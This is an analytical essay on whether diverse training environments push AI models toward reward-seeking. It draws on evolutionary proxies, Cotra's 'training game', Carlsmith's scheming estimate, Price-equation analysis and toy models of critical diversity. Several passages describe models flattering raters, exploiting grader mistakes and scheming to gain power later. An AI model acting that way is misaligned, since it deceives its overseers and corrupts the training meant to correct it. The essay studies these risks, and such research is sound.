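Experiments with digital organisms, which are computer programs that evolve, can test adaptation to far more novelty. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* describes populations that first evolved in constant or changing environments and then faced 127 new tasks for 30,000 generations. When the mutation rate was fixed, the earlier environment made no marked difference to how many tasks they mastered. When the mutation rate could evolve, populations from regularly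 alternating environments mastered a median of about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor. Their advantage came from a higher mutation rate, which made the populations change faster without requiring any individual to behave more flexibly.

A history of variable conditions sometimes helps animals deal with change, mostly when the new conditions resemble the old ones. Variability selection, an influential hypothesis about human origins, similarly attributes human adaptability to an unstable ancestral climate. But an adaptable animal doesn't necessarily want descendants, and it can use its abilities to get food or status.

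### Simulated evolution in changing environments

Simulations let researchers vary the environment while holding everything else constant. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), Kashtan, Noor and Alon measured how many generations a random population needed to reach a goal, and found that changing the goal along the way could reduce that number.

Some of these simulations evolved logic circuits, whose fitness was the share of input combinations for which they gave the right output. One goal was for a circuit with four inputs to switch on if exactly one of the first two inputs was on *and* exactly one of the last two was on. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". The experimenters switched between the goals every 20 generations. Circuits evolved for only one goal had about ten components, all tangled together. Those evolved under both goals typically had eleven components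 in three separate parts. Two parts each checked one pair of inputs, which both goals required, and a few mutations could rewire the third part when the goal changed.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports, in its summary of this line of work, that switching between goals helped more when the goals were harder. If one goal took ten times as long as another to reach under constant conditions, the speedup from switching was about five times as large. Switching helped when the goals shared parts, but randomly chosen goals usually just disrupted the search.

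They also give a simple mathematical model of why variety helps. An organism receives two numbers and must produce two numbers. Consider just the first output, which the organism calculates as

output = a × (first input) + b × (second input)

In environment 1, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 will work. Large values are costly to maintain, and the cost is proportional to a² + b². The cheapest solution is therefore a = b = ½, which means that the organism averages the two inputs. In environment 2, the inputs are 1 and −1, and the correct output is still 1. Averaging now gives 0. An organism that must succeed in both environments has to satisfy

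a + b = 1 and a − b = 1

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which means copying the first input and ignoring the second.

Averaging is a kind of proxy in this model. It works as long as the two inputs agree, and it is less demanding than the rule that works everywhere. When a second environment is added, averaging fails and the population evolves the general rule. This is probably the clearest formal support from evolution for claim 2, that enough variation makes every proxy fail somewhere. But the general rule is still a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs, and nothing in the model represents fitness or chooses actions to increase it. The population also drifts back to averaging if the environment stops changing.

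Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved logic circuits and folded RNA molecules to test how a history of changing goals affects a population's ability to adapt to a new one. After a few thousand generations of changing goals, populations could often readapt to a familiar goal within a single generation, with only one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved for a constant goal took about a dozen times as many generations to reach the same goal. The populations with changing goals had developed what Parter and colleagues call genetic triggers, positions in the genome where a small change switches between two ready-made structures. These populations also adapted quickly to new goals built from the same kinds of parts as the old ones. On goals picked at random, they did no better than populations with a constant history, and sometimes worse.

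Variety can also fail to produce a general solution even when one exists. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated a network of genes that control an organism's development. Each of eight possible target bodies had a different combination of features such as wings and antennae, but the population experienced only three of them. The researchers then gave the evolved networks random starting conditions and recorded which bodies the networks tended to produce.

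| Conditions during evolution | Bodies the networks tended to produce |
|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One compromise body that matched none of the three targets |
| New target every 4 million generations | The first target only |
| New target every 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| New target every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three of the unseen ones |
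| New target every 20,000 generations, with some random noise | Past targets mostly, with somewhat more of the unseen ones |
| The same without noise, but with a cost for strong connections between genes | Similar to the result with noise |
| The same without noise, but with a cost that favored fewer connections | All eight targets |

No rate of environmental change was enough by itself to produce all eight bodies. Without extra pressures, the networks at first became better at producing unseen bodies, then got worse as they memorized the three they had experienced. Full generalization required a moderate penalty on network complexity. By analogy, animals in a changing world might accumulate a separate solution for each familiar condition unless something favors a single general solution.

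### Does anything pursue fitness itself?

None of the animal studies or simulations above shows an organism that represents inclusive fitness and acts to increase it. Some birds come closer by following a "win-stay, lose-switch" rule, in which they return to a site where they bred successfully and move after a failure. This rule uses the bird's own breeding success as feedback, which is much nearer to the true target than food or shelter. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* questions whether the rule still works when conditions change quickly, since last year's success may then be a poor guide to next year's.

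Other animals choose habitats by how well they perform there. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that this should avoid ecological traps as long as the animal assesses its performance accurately, whereas an inborn preference can keep a population trapped for a long time. Performance is a broader and more direct measure than an inborn preference, but the animal still has to judge it by something it can perceive, such as how well it is feeding.

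Humans are the best candidates for pursuing fitness, because they can understand the concept. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares (So8res), argues that they don't pursue it. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that some people make all their major life decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. On this view, humans are mediocre fitness maximizers whose environment has changed too fast. The sex drive used to lead reliably to children, and selection has had little time to respond to birth control.

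Sperm donation is an awkward case for this view. The commenter TekhneMakre noted that sperm banks pay donors, whereas a man who wanted as many descendants as possible should be eager to donate and might even pay to do it. Martin Randall answered that the banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, that customers pass over many of those accepted, and that the rules for donors make it harder to find a partner. These points weaken the example somewhat, but they don't explain why so few men apply.

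Rob Bensinger suggested another test. In rich countries, having many children with modest prospects may produce more descendants than investing heavily in one or two, so a parent who was maximizing fitness should find this tempting, even if the children would be less happy. Tekofsky granted that poorer parents have more children, and proposed that richer ones may overestimate how much their investment increases the number of their descendants. She would also count people as maximizers if fear or other emotions prevent them from doing what they know would be best. But if mistakes and conflicting emotions are both compatible with maximizing fitness, it is hard to say what behavior would show that someone isn't maximizing it. It seems more accurate to say that many people want children, some very strongly, and that this desire competes with others.

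### Rival explanations

Several explanations for the persistence of proxies don't depend on stable environments, or not entirely.

**No ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness.** In the same discussion, AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution shapes a person's values only indirectly, through the brain's reward system and ways of learning. Values then form during life around concepts the person has. Since no ancestor had this concept, selection never had a chance to favor brains that came to value inclusive fitness. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if a reward system shaped by other concepts made modern people care about this one as soon as they learned it.

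James Payor replied that ancestors did have related ideas, such as having a multitude of descendants or a powerful family. Grandchildren are a stronger example. Our ancestors could count them, and the number of surviving grandchildren is a far better guide to fitness than comfort, curiosity or status. Someone whose only motive was to have more grandchildren would plausibly have more of them than a typical person, perhaps even in the ancestral environment. Yet most people only mildly prefer a few grandchildren to none, and many would dislike the thought of a hundred. If selection failed to strengthen a desire for something so familiar, a missing concept can't be the whole explanation.

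The grandchild counter might not have won. It would have had to work out that rest, play and friendship eventually lead to grandchildren, and in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an appetite can outperform a correct goal combined with poor judgment. But selection could have added a strong desire for grandchildren to the existing drives instead of replacing them. That would have avoided most of the problem, so the weakness of the desire still needs explaining. Pope replied to Payor that people do tend to value inclusive fitness less than the related ideas their ancestors had, which is what this explanation predicts.

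**Fitness gives no usable signal within a lifetime.** Robson argued that offspring arrive too rarely for an animal to learn much from them. The animal also couldn't tell which of its thousands of earlier actions had helped produce them. The frog that never sees its tadpoles is an extreme case. This is a strong reason for animals to *learn* from proxies such as food and pain.

Delayed feedback from reproduction is a weaker reason for animals and humans to *want* only proxies. Selection can strengthen an inborn desire over many generations without such feedback, and a person can plan for a result they have never experienced. For example, a man with no children can understand that donating sperm could lead to a hundred. The explanation therefore works best for animals with little foresight. Birds that move after a failed breeding season also show that reproduction sometimes provides feedback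 soon enough to be useful.

**Genes cannot easily specify an abstract concept.** The commenter TurnTrout argued that evolution can't directly adjust high-level features of thought. A gene can affect how sensitive the tongue is to sugar, but it is much harder to see how a gene could attach desire to a concept like "my genetic contribution to later generations", which each brain would have to learn and might store differently.

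Kin detection both supports this argument and shows its limits. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, humans evolved a system that estimates genetic relatedness, a fairly abstract quantity. But the system relies on concrete cues specified by genes, and it follows those cues even when people believe that a sibling is adopted. TurnTrout also observed that humans ended up with complex values, so at least one kind of brain can acquire them easily.

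Pope argued that training acts directly on an AI model's values and thinking, whereas evolution could act only on the genes that build a brain. Payor disagreed, arguing that training can't act directly on a neatly separated set of values either. It makes whatever small changes improve the results, and could build up a similar jumble of motives.

**Proxies were already near-optimal.** If hunger, lust, fear and love of one's children produced almost as many descendants as perfect calculation would have, a desire for fitness would have added little, and the extra thinking would have taken time and energy. TekhneMakre suggested that organisms evolve to get by with as little calculation as possible. But if the argument about grandchildren is right, ancestral humans were well short of the optimum. This explanation also depends on stability, because the proxies could remain near-optimal only if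 they kept working.

**Fitness was never a target.** The writer Kaj Sotala has argued that fitness measures the strength of selection and isn't its target. In industrial England, soot gave dark peppered moths better camouflage, so they became more common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths had the advantage again. The favored moths had higher fitness in both periods, but only because "fitness" means whatever advantage they had. On this view, humans never had a single goal to abandon, because selection favored particular traits at particular times, such as caring for one's children. Humans still largely have the drives that it favored.

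Sotala is right that selection can act only on traits that exist, and that it often reverses direction. But in both reversals, the moths that left more descendants became more common. A heritable tendency to pursue descendants successfully would have had an advantage in all these environments, if it had existed. This consistent pattern is enough to make fitness the true target in the sense that matters to the hypothesis, even though nobody set it as a goal. The target's exact definition is less clear. TurnTrout pointed out that ancestral selection fits both a target of passing on genes and a wider one of passing on any information that makes up a person, because no ancestor ever had to choose between them.

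The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if environments became unstable while everything else stayed the same:

| Explanation | Expected result of removing only stability |
|---|---|
| Stability preserved the proxies | Fixed proxies weaken, and pursuit of fitness might replace them |
| No ancestor had the concept | Fixed proxies weaken, but nobody pursues inclusive fitness; desires for children or grandchildren might grow stronger |
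| No usable signal | Animals learn from faster signals, such as food and safety, and stay trapped where those mislead them |
| Genes cannot specify the concept | Animals evolve more cues, with rules for when to use each |
| Proxies were near-optimal | Proxies lose their advantage, so pursuing fitness becomes worthwhile if it is possible at all |
| Fitness was never a target | Selection favors one trait after another as conditions change |

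The biological evidence better fits explanations that predict learning and additional cues than those that predict a shift to pursuing fitness. Finches from a variable habitat are more flexible, and people have a second way to recognize siblings when the first is unavailable. Stability can therefore help explain why particular proxies lasted, such as insects' attraction to polarized light, but not why no known animal pursues fitness instead.

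Contraception is the closest humans have come to a real test. It let people have sex without having children, and many people now understand inclusive fitness, so selection could in principle begin to favor those who value fitness itself. Tekofsky expects that within a few generations, most people will descend from those who wanted children, regardless of their sex drive. Wanting children is closer to the true target than lust is, but it is still a proxy, because a parent can love an adopted child as much as a genetic one.

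## Why might training across many environments favor reward-seeking?

Suppose a company trains one model in three environments. In the first, the model repairs software and a test suite scores the result. In the second, it answers customers' questions and human raters score the answers. In the third, it fills in spreadsheets and a program compares them with a reference solution. A drive to make tests pass earns reward only in the software environment. A drive to sound friendly and confident may please the raters, but it doesn't help the model fix bugs or fill in spreadsheets correctly.

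Working out what the grader will score highly, and then producing it, can help in all three environments. Training in each one strengthens reward-seeking a little, and these gains add up over many updates. Training strengthens a local proxy in one environment but weakens it in the others, so those changes largely cancel.

The argument assumes that thinking about the grader raises the score by more than the extra time and mistakes lower it. It also assumes that what the model learns in one environment affects its behavior in the others. Otherwise the proxy drives from different environments don't cancel out, and the model keeps a gated bundle of them, with one drive for software and another for customers.

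### Where the argument came from

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes an imaginary company that uses reinforcement learning to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice. Much of the reward comes from human judgments. Cotra expects Alex to "play the training game", meaning that it would make its behavior look as good as possible to the people scoring it and disregard what they intended whenever doing so earns more reward.

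Cotra's main reason is that graders make mistakes. A rater who is wrong about a fact will reward a model for agreeing, so a completely honest model earns less reward than one that tells raters what they want to hear. In the main argument, diversity is a source of ability. A model could predict one narrow kind of text, such as wedding announcements in the *New York Times*, by memorizing every sentence, but to predict many kinds accurately it has to learn general principles, because there is too much to memorize. Cotra expects varied reinforcement learning tasks to build general skills in the same way, which Alex needs to play the training game well.

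An appendix to *Without specific countermeasures* first considers diversity as a possible safeguard. It cites an agent that learned to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow during training, and when the agent later had to choose between gems and yellow objects, it went for the yellow objects. If the gems had come in many colors, the agent would have been more likely to learn to look for gems. Similarly, raters with different biases might cancel out each other's errors, so that honesty is the only policy that works with all of them.

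According to the appendix, varying the raters would probably not work on a model like Alex that understands its own situation. Alex could guess from clues what sort of person was scoring it, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone. More varied raters would change the best way to earn reward without giving the model any reason to stop trying to earn it.

Diversity could even make reward-seeking more likely. In a narrow set of tasks, a model loses little by following simple rules that worked before, and developers might be able to arrange the tasks so that being helpful, honest and harmless always earns the most reward. No short list of rules covers a very diverse set with many tricky cases. There, a model would probably do better by working out how to maximize reward in the current episode, and its advantage over a rule-following model would grow with the share of situations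 unlike any it had seen.

This is essentially the AI half of the hypothesis, but Cotra allows that a model might not care about reward for its own sake. In the main essay, she calls it very plausible that Alex would have a complicated mixture of other motives, citing human evolution as the precedent. A model with such motives might still play the training game to satisfy them.

A debate about "wrapper-minds" produced a stronger version of the claim. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned a common picture of advanced AI, in which a fixed final goal wraps around all of a system's abilities and directs them, but they cannot change it. *In defense of wrapper minds* replied that training that selects for good performance across a sufficiently diverse set of environments will "necessarily" find a system that pursues the function that training optimizes.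 Any other goal would sometimes distract the system from that function, so training would gradually remove it.

One commenter on the post objected that this was circular. If a model trained in many environments didn't pursue reward, a defender could always answer that the environments weren't diverse enough. The commenter also pointed out that a capable model with some unrelated goal could earn just as much reward by pursuing reward as a means to that goal. Each new environment also gives a model more information about what earns reward, but this may change the model's beliefs without changing its goals.

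The post's author then defined "sufficiently diverse" without mentioning the outcome. Environments are diverse enough when the rules a model would need for all of them don't fit in its limited memory. The model then has to invent new rules as it goes, and the author expected training to direct this ability toward reward.

That answers the objection that the argument is circular, because one could in principle measure how many rules fit. It is less convincing about which goals the ability would serve. The first commenter thought a model could use it as a temporary tool for whatever goals it already had. A further reply suggested that a model could infer a goal such as "win this game of Go" from the context without representing reward. This would seem to need less memory than also representing the reward function, so limited memory doesn't clearly favor reward-seeking.

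Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human and understands its situation. A schemer performs well in training to gain power later, whereas a reward-seeking model wants the reward itself. The estimate assumes training on diverse tasks, but the introduction doesn't present that diversity as a cause of scheming. Carlsmith also raises two problems for scheming that apply to reward-seeking. First, training changes a model in small steps, so its motives can change from one set to another only if each step along the way improves the score. Second, extra reasoning about how to do well in training puts a model at a disadvantage, which developers could increase by putting models under time pressure.

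### Gains and losses in the Price equation

The Price equation, ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs], shows more exactly when the gains and losses of a local proxy cancel. As before, s is an attempt's trait score and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the attempt's probability. Soubki and colleagues derive the equation by comparing the average score before and after the update. The new average is E[ω(s + Δs)], and subtracting the old average, E[s], gives ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]. Because ω averages 1, E[ωs] − E[s] is the covariance of ω and s.

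With several environments, the covariance splits up neatly. An update shifts probability between possible attempts at the same task but doesn't change how often each task comes up, so ω averages 1 within each environment too. If environment e supplies a share pₑ of the tasks, then

Cov(ω, s) = Σ pₑ Covₑ(ω, s)

In other words, the total covariance is the weighted average of the covariances inside the environments. Suppose the three environments from the start of this section supply equal shares, and that a reader can tell from each attempt's written reasoning whether the model was following the software proxy, thinking about the grader, or both. Each trait initially appears in half of the attempts everywhere. With invented numbers, one update might look like this:

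| Trait | Software | Customers | Spreadsheets | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the software proxy | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Thinks about the grader | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Thinking about the grader rises from 50% to 52% of attempts, while the software proxy stays at 50% overall, as the argument predicts. But the proxy now appears in 58% of attempts at software tasks and 46% of attempts at other tasks, so it has become a well-adapted part of a gated bundle. If further updates go the same way, the model will end up following the proxy in nearly all software tasks and almost nowhere else.

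Training across many environments holds back a proxy only if the model can't adjust its behavior separately in each one. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, the model can adjust to each prompt fully separately, because each of the 512 prompts has its own adjustable numbers and an update changes only those for prompts in the current batch. Such a system can learn a separate answer for every prompt without any general strategy. A language model uses the same weights for all its tasks, so some of what it learns in one environment should carry over to others. The argument for reward-seeking requires proxies to carry over fairly strongly, because otherwise the model could learn a different proxy for each environment.

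The other term in the equation, E[ω Δs], is zero for anything visible in the output, but reward-seeking depends partly on what happens inside the model. An update could leave the probability of every output unchanged while raising the share of attempts that the model produces by predicting the grader's response from 10% to 30%. The covariance would be zero, and the whole increase of 20 percentage points would come from E[ω Δs]. A model could therefore become more of a reward-seeker without any immediate change in its behavior.

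Measuring that term is difficult because the model may come to represent the same idea differently. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem when they tracked 15 internal features of a small model as it trained on math word problems. They measured the features at one layer and trained only the later layers, which kept the second term at zero. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. The covariance predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98. The features stopped changing much after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. So an early association with reward doesn't guarantee that a trait will keep growing.

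A positive covariance doesn't show that the trait helped produce the reward. Soubki and colleagues compare traits that spread without contributing to reward to the floppy ears and curled tails of silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness. If the best attempts at hard problems contain long reasoning, and long reasoning often happens to mention graders, mentions of graders could become more common without improving the attempts. The equation can describe how reward-seeking would become dominant, but it can't be used to predict that reward-seeking will have the larger covariance, because calculating ω requires the model that results from the update.

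### An experiment with unreliable hints

In the paper's main experiment, the proxy was a hint whose accuracy the researchers could set. Soubki and colleagues gave a small language model arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four possible answers and a hint like "Another person suggested D." The model earned reward only for choosing the correct answer. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control group trained without hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

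The researchers then showed every model the same 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. They measured how much more often each model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Accuracy of hints during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
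| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four possible answers, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Copying became a habit only in runs where the hints were right more often than that, as expected if cue validity determines whether a proxy survives. Averaged over the runs in each condition, the change predicted by the covariance was within 0.016 of the measured change.

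The run at 50% is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that training finds whatever earns the most reward. A model that copied every hint there would be right half the time. The control models learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so a much better strategy was available, but one run still ended up copying. Updates strengthen whatever goes along with reward in the model's current attempts. Copying is easy from the start, whereas a small model probably has to learn to do the arithmetic reliably. Reward-seeking could face the same disadvantage if a model is initially bad at guessing what graders want.

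Each run had only one kind of task and one level of hint accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test diversity, but it does suggest how diversity could work. Suppose half of a model's tasks came with hints that were right 90% of the time, and the other half with hints that were right 10% of the time. If nothing distinguished the two halves, the hints would be 50% accurate overall, which would weaken the copying proxy compared with 90% accuracy. If a label identified the reliable hints, the model could learn a gated proxy, copying those hints and ignoring the rest.

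### When a gated bundle does better

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on gating. Suppose that each environment needs its own proxy, which earns 0.9 there and 0.5 anywhere else. Reward-seeking earns 0.8 everywhere because the model sometimes misjudges the grader. A gated bundle has the right proxy for every environment and earns 0.9, minus 0.02 for each proxy it stores.

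| Environments | One local proxy | Gated bundle | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.90** | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | **0.86** | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.63 | **0.84** | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.58 | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.78 | **0.80** |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.70 | **0.80** |

Reward-seeking beats a single local proxy once there are two environments, but it only ties with the gated bundle at five and needs more than five to beat it. The informal argument usually makes the first comparison, which makes reward-seeking look almost inevitable.

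In general, the bundle stays ahead while the number of proxies it stores is less than

(0.9 − 0.8) / (cost of storing each proxy)

At a penalty of 0.02 the limit is 5 proxies, and at 0.001 it is 100. Because the limit is on the number of proxies, the number of environments can grow much larger. If each proxy works in 200 environments, the bundle stays ahead until there are 1,000 environments at a penalty of 0.02, or 20,000 at 0.001. Adding hundreds of programming tasks with similar test suites may therefore not make reward-seeking any more competitive.

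The penalty for gating has two plausible sources. One is memory, as *In defense of wrapper minds* argues. The other is that a model may confuse two environments, use the wrong proxy, and earn 0.5 instead of 0.9. A penalty of 0.02 per proxy would result if each additional proxy made such mistakes 5 percentage points more common. That increase seems high for tasks as different as repairing software and answering customers, which any competent language model can tell apart from the first few lines. It is more realistic for environments that look alike but have different graders, such as two programming tasks where one grader only runs tests and the other also marks down messy code.

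Cotra's point about unfamiliar situations is a better argument for reward-seeking. A bundle can store proxies only for kinds of environment the model has already encountered. Suppose gating carries no penalty, but a share f of episodes come from environments where no stored proxy works. The bundle then earns 0.9 − 0.4f on average, which falls below 0.8 when f exceeds one quarter. A constant supply of new kinds of task could therefore favor reward-seeking over the bundle even if the model had unlimited memory. A large but fixed collection couldn't, because the model would eventually have a proxy for every task.

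A model might do better still by using its proxies in familiar environments and thinking about the grader only in unfamiliar ones. If a quarter of its episodes were unfamiliar and it could tell the two apart without losing any reward, it would earn 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.875, more than either pure strategy. Training would then favor reward-seeking only as a fallback for tasks the model doesn't recognize, which is considerably weaker than a general disposition to seek reward.

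The result also depends on how well the model can predict its graders. If better reasoning raised the reward-seeker's score from 0.8 to 0.89, the reward-seeker would match a bundle of one proxy, even with a penalty of only 0.01. At 0.92, it would beat the local proxy in that proxy's home environment, so diversity would be unnecessary. Time pressure of the kind Carlsmith suggests would have the opposite effect if it hurt reward-seeking more than it hurt simple rules. So a finding that more capable models seek reward more often would not show that diverse training was responsible.

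The calculation uses "reward-seeking" to mean any strategy that earns 0.8 in every environment, so it does not distinguish pursuing reward from pursuing something else that stays constant across the environments.

### Predictors that hold across environments

Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which a model must learn only the patterns that hold across environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) trained models to classify handwritten digits as low or high. They deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. They also colored the digits so that color matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test.

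With ordinary training, the model relied on color and got about 17% of the test images right. With the new method, it got about 67%. The new method penalized the model when the best way to use its internal description of an image differed between environments. Color predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments, but only color's reliability varied between them, so the penalty pushed the model toward shape.

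Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments such a method needs. Several unreliable cues can combine into one that looks reliable. Suppose cue A has a strength of 0.8 in one environment and 0.4 in another, and cue B has the reverse. Each cue varies, but their sum is 1.2 in both environments, so a method that looks for constant cues may accept the sum. A third environment in which both cues have a strength of 0.2 would show that the sum also varies, since it would be 0.4 there. For a simple linear model, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the number of environments generally has to exceed the number of independent unreliable cues. With more complicated relationships between cues and data, the method could fail badly on test data that differed enough from the training data.

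*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop the original method, later compared many techniques for generalizing to new environments. It found that ordinary training, done carefully, did about as well as the specialized techniques on standard image datasets. Under additional assumptions about how the environments vary, a different algorithm later designed by Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues needs far fewer environments, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of unreliable cues.

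The proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues gives a reason not to assume that a proxy for reward must be simple. A combination of politeness, length and confident wording might predict reward consistently across several environments even if each feature alone fails in some of them. New environments help rule out such combinations only if they vary the features together in new ways.

The argument for reward-seeking also has a gap, because ordinary reinforcement learning lacks two constraints that invariant risk minimization imposes. The first penalizes a model for relying on cues that vary. The second requires the model to use its internal description in the same way in every environment, which is meant to prevent gating, where a model switches between proxies depending on the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the average reward, and the prompt usually contains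 plenty of information about which environment a language model is in. If the model can use that information to choose the proxy that works there, training will reward it for doing so.

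## How much environmental diversity would reward-seeking need?

Even if a finished reward-seeker would earn more reward than a finished bundle of local proxies, training may never produce the reward-seeker. Training strengthens what a model already does, and a model might start out thinking about its grader in only one attempt in a hundred, or one in ten thousand. While the habit is rare, the model gets better at each task by other means, and the advantage of thinking about the grader may disappear before the habit can spread. *Physics of RL* treats this as a race between reward-seeking and those other ways of improving. Its main result is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win.

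### Three quantities that change during training

The toy model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the AI model reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly; in all other attempts, it doesn't. For a single environment, let

- p be the share of attempts that are reward-seeking,
- a be the average reward of those attempts, which the post calls reward-seeking skill,
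- b be the average reward of all other attempts, which it calls local skill.

The average reward is then

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and earn 0.8, while the rest earn 0.2, the average is 0.206.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The post therefore writes each as an S-shaped function of an underlying number that can take any value, and training changes these underlying numbers. Call them z for p, x for a and y for b. If each moves in the direction that raises R, calculus gives

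dz/dt = α_z · p(1 − p) · (a − b)

dx/dt = α_x · p · a(1 − a)

dy/dt = α_y · (1 − p) · b(1 − b)

The post calls a − b the skill gap, and reward-seeking becomes more common while this gap is positive. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the AI model practices it, and improves more slowly as it nears perfection. The constants α, called "learnabilities", set how fast each quantity changes. With all three learnabilities equal to 1 and the numbers above, y initially moves about 27 times as fast as z, because local skill gets 99% of the practice and a habit that appears in 1% of attempts has few chances to be reinforced.

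Both skills can eventually reach 1, so an AI model can earn full reward with or without thinking about reward. Once local skill has caught up, nothing increases reward-seeking any further.

### One environment

*Physics of RL* finds two ways that initially rare reward-seeking can take over in a single environment. In the first, reward-seeking attempts already do better, and local skill improves too slowly to close the gap in time. In the second, there is no gap at first, but reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to create one.

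The second way has a simple threshold. If the two skills start out equal, reward-seeking skill pulls ahead only if

α_x · p > α_y · (1 − p)

At p = 1%, reward-seeking skill has to be more than 99 times as learnable as local skill, because it gets so much less practice. At p = 0.1%, the factor is 999. A difference that large is possible. A commenter on the post suggested that explicit reasoning about reward might help a model find effective strategies, even if the model reasons badly about reward at first. But the same commenter also thought it quite plausible that drives specific to one context would make the best strategies easier to find, which would favor local skill.

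### Many identical environments

The toy model next assumes N environments with the same starting values and the same learnabilities. They are identical only in these numbers and could be quite different tasks. What the AI model learns in one environment also carries over to the others to some degree, and the post allows this transfer to differ among the habit of reward-seeking, the skill at it, and local skill. If a fraction c of each change carries over, every learnability is multiplied by

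1 + (N − 1)·c

With full transfer, 100 environments make a habit grow 100 times as fast as one environment would. With no transfer, the other 99 don't speed up its growth. The equations otherwise stay the same, so the number of environments matters only through these multipliers.

The post's main example is a case in which reward-seeking has a head start in skill and transfers well, while local skill hardly transfers. A simplified version can be solved exactly. Hold reward-seeking skill at 0.8, start local skill at 0.2, set the other learnabilities to 1, and let the habit transfer fully and local skill not at all. Dividing the equation for p by the equation for b removes time:

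dp / [p²(1 − p)] = N · (0.8 − b) / [b²(1 − b)²] · db

Integrating the right side from b = 0.2 to b = 0.8 gives 3.91 × N, which is the total push reward-seeking gets before local skill catches up. Integrating the left side from the initial share p₀ to one half gives the push it needs to reach half of all attempts:

1/p₀ − 2 + ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀]

| Initial share of reward-seeking attempts | Environments needed to reach half of attempts |
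|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 1% | 27 |
| 0.1% | 257 |
| 0.01% | 2,558 |

Each of these figures is a critical diversity, the number of environments above which reward-seeking comes to dominate. The figures would be somewhat lower if reward-seeking skill could improve too. In that case, reward-seeking would usually keep its lead once past the halfway point, because it would then get most of the practice.

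Each time the initial share p falls by a factor of ten, the critical diversity rises by a factor of about ten, so the plot is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. This is because N and p enter the equations only as the product N × p while p is small. Doubling the number of environments therefore speeds up the habit's growth as much as doubling how often the habit appears in each one. The line bends slightly for the values at the top of the table because p is no longer small there.

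The result depends heavily on how fast a rare habit grows. *Physics of RL* compares its equations to replicator dynamics, a standard description of how strategies spread in a population. In the usual form, which *replicator dynamics* illustrates with coffee-sharing students, a strategy's share grows in proportion to that share times the strategy's advantage over the average. The equations above contain an additional factor of p(1 − p), which makes rare habits grow much more slowly. Without that factor, the earlier example would need one environment at an initial share of 1% and three at 0.01%. Critical diversity would then depend on the logarithm of the initial share and would hardly be an obstacle. The straight line that the post reports fits the slower version, which is also what basic policy-gradient methods give when a model chooses among strategies in the standard way.

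### If local skills transfer a little

The straight line also depends on local skill not carrying over to other environments. Suppose instead that, in the case with an initial share of 1%, a small part of each improvement in local skill carries over to every other environment.

| Transfer of local skill | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 1% | 36 |
| 3% | 120 |
| 5% | No number is enough |

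At 5% transfer, adding environments still speeds up reward-seeking relative to local skill, but by at most a factor of 20, and this example needs about 26. If reward-seeking's initial share were 0.1%, local skill would have to transfer by less than 0.4%. So the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more local all other skills must be.

The toy model's division between general reward-seeking and local skill looks like its weakest part as a description of language models. A commenter objected that generality doesn't separate reward-seeking from other skills, since arithmetic probably generalizes well too. The post's author agreed, and guessed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want are also general without being "hacky". Careful reading, checking one's work and breaking a problem into parts are all useful in software, spreadsheets and customer service, but the toy model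 counts them as local skill. Varied training would strengthen these skills along with reward-seeking, and might strengthen them first because they are more common at the start.

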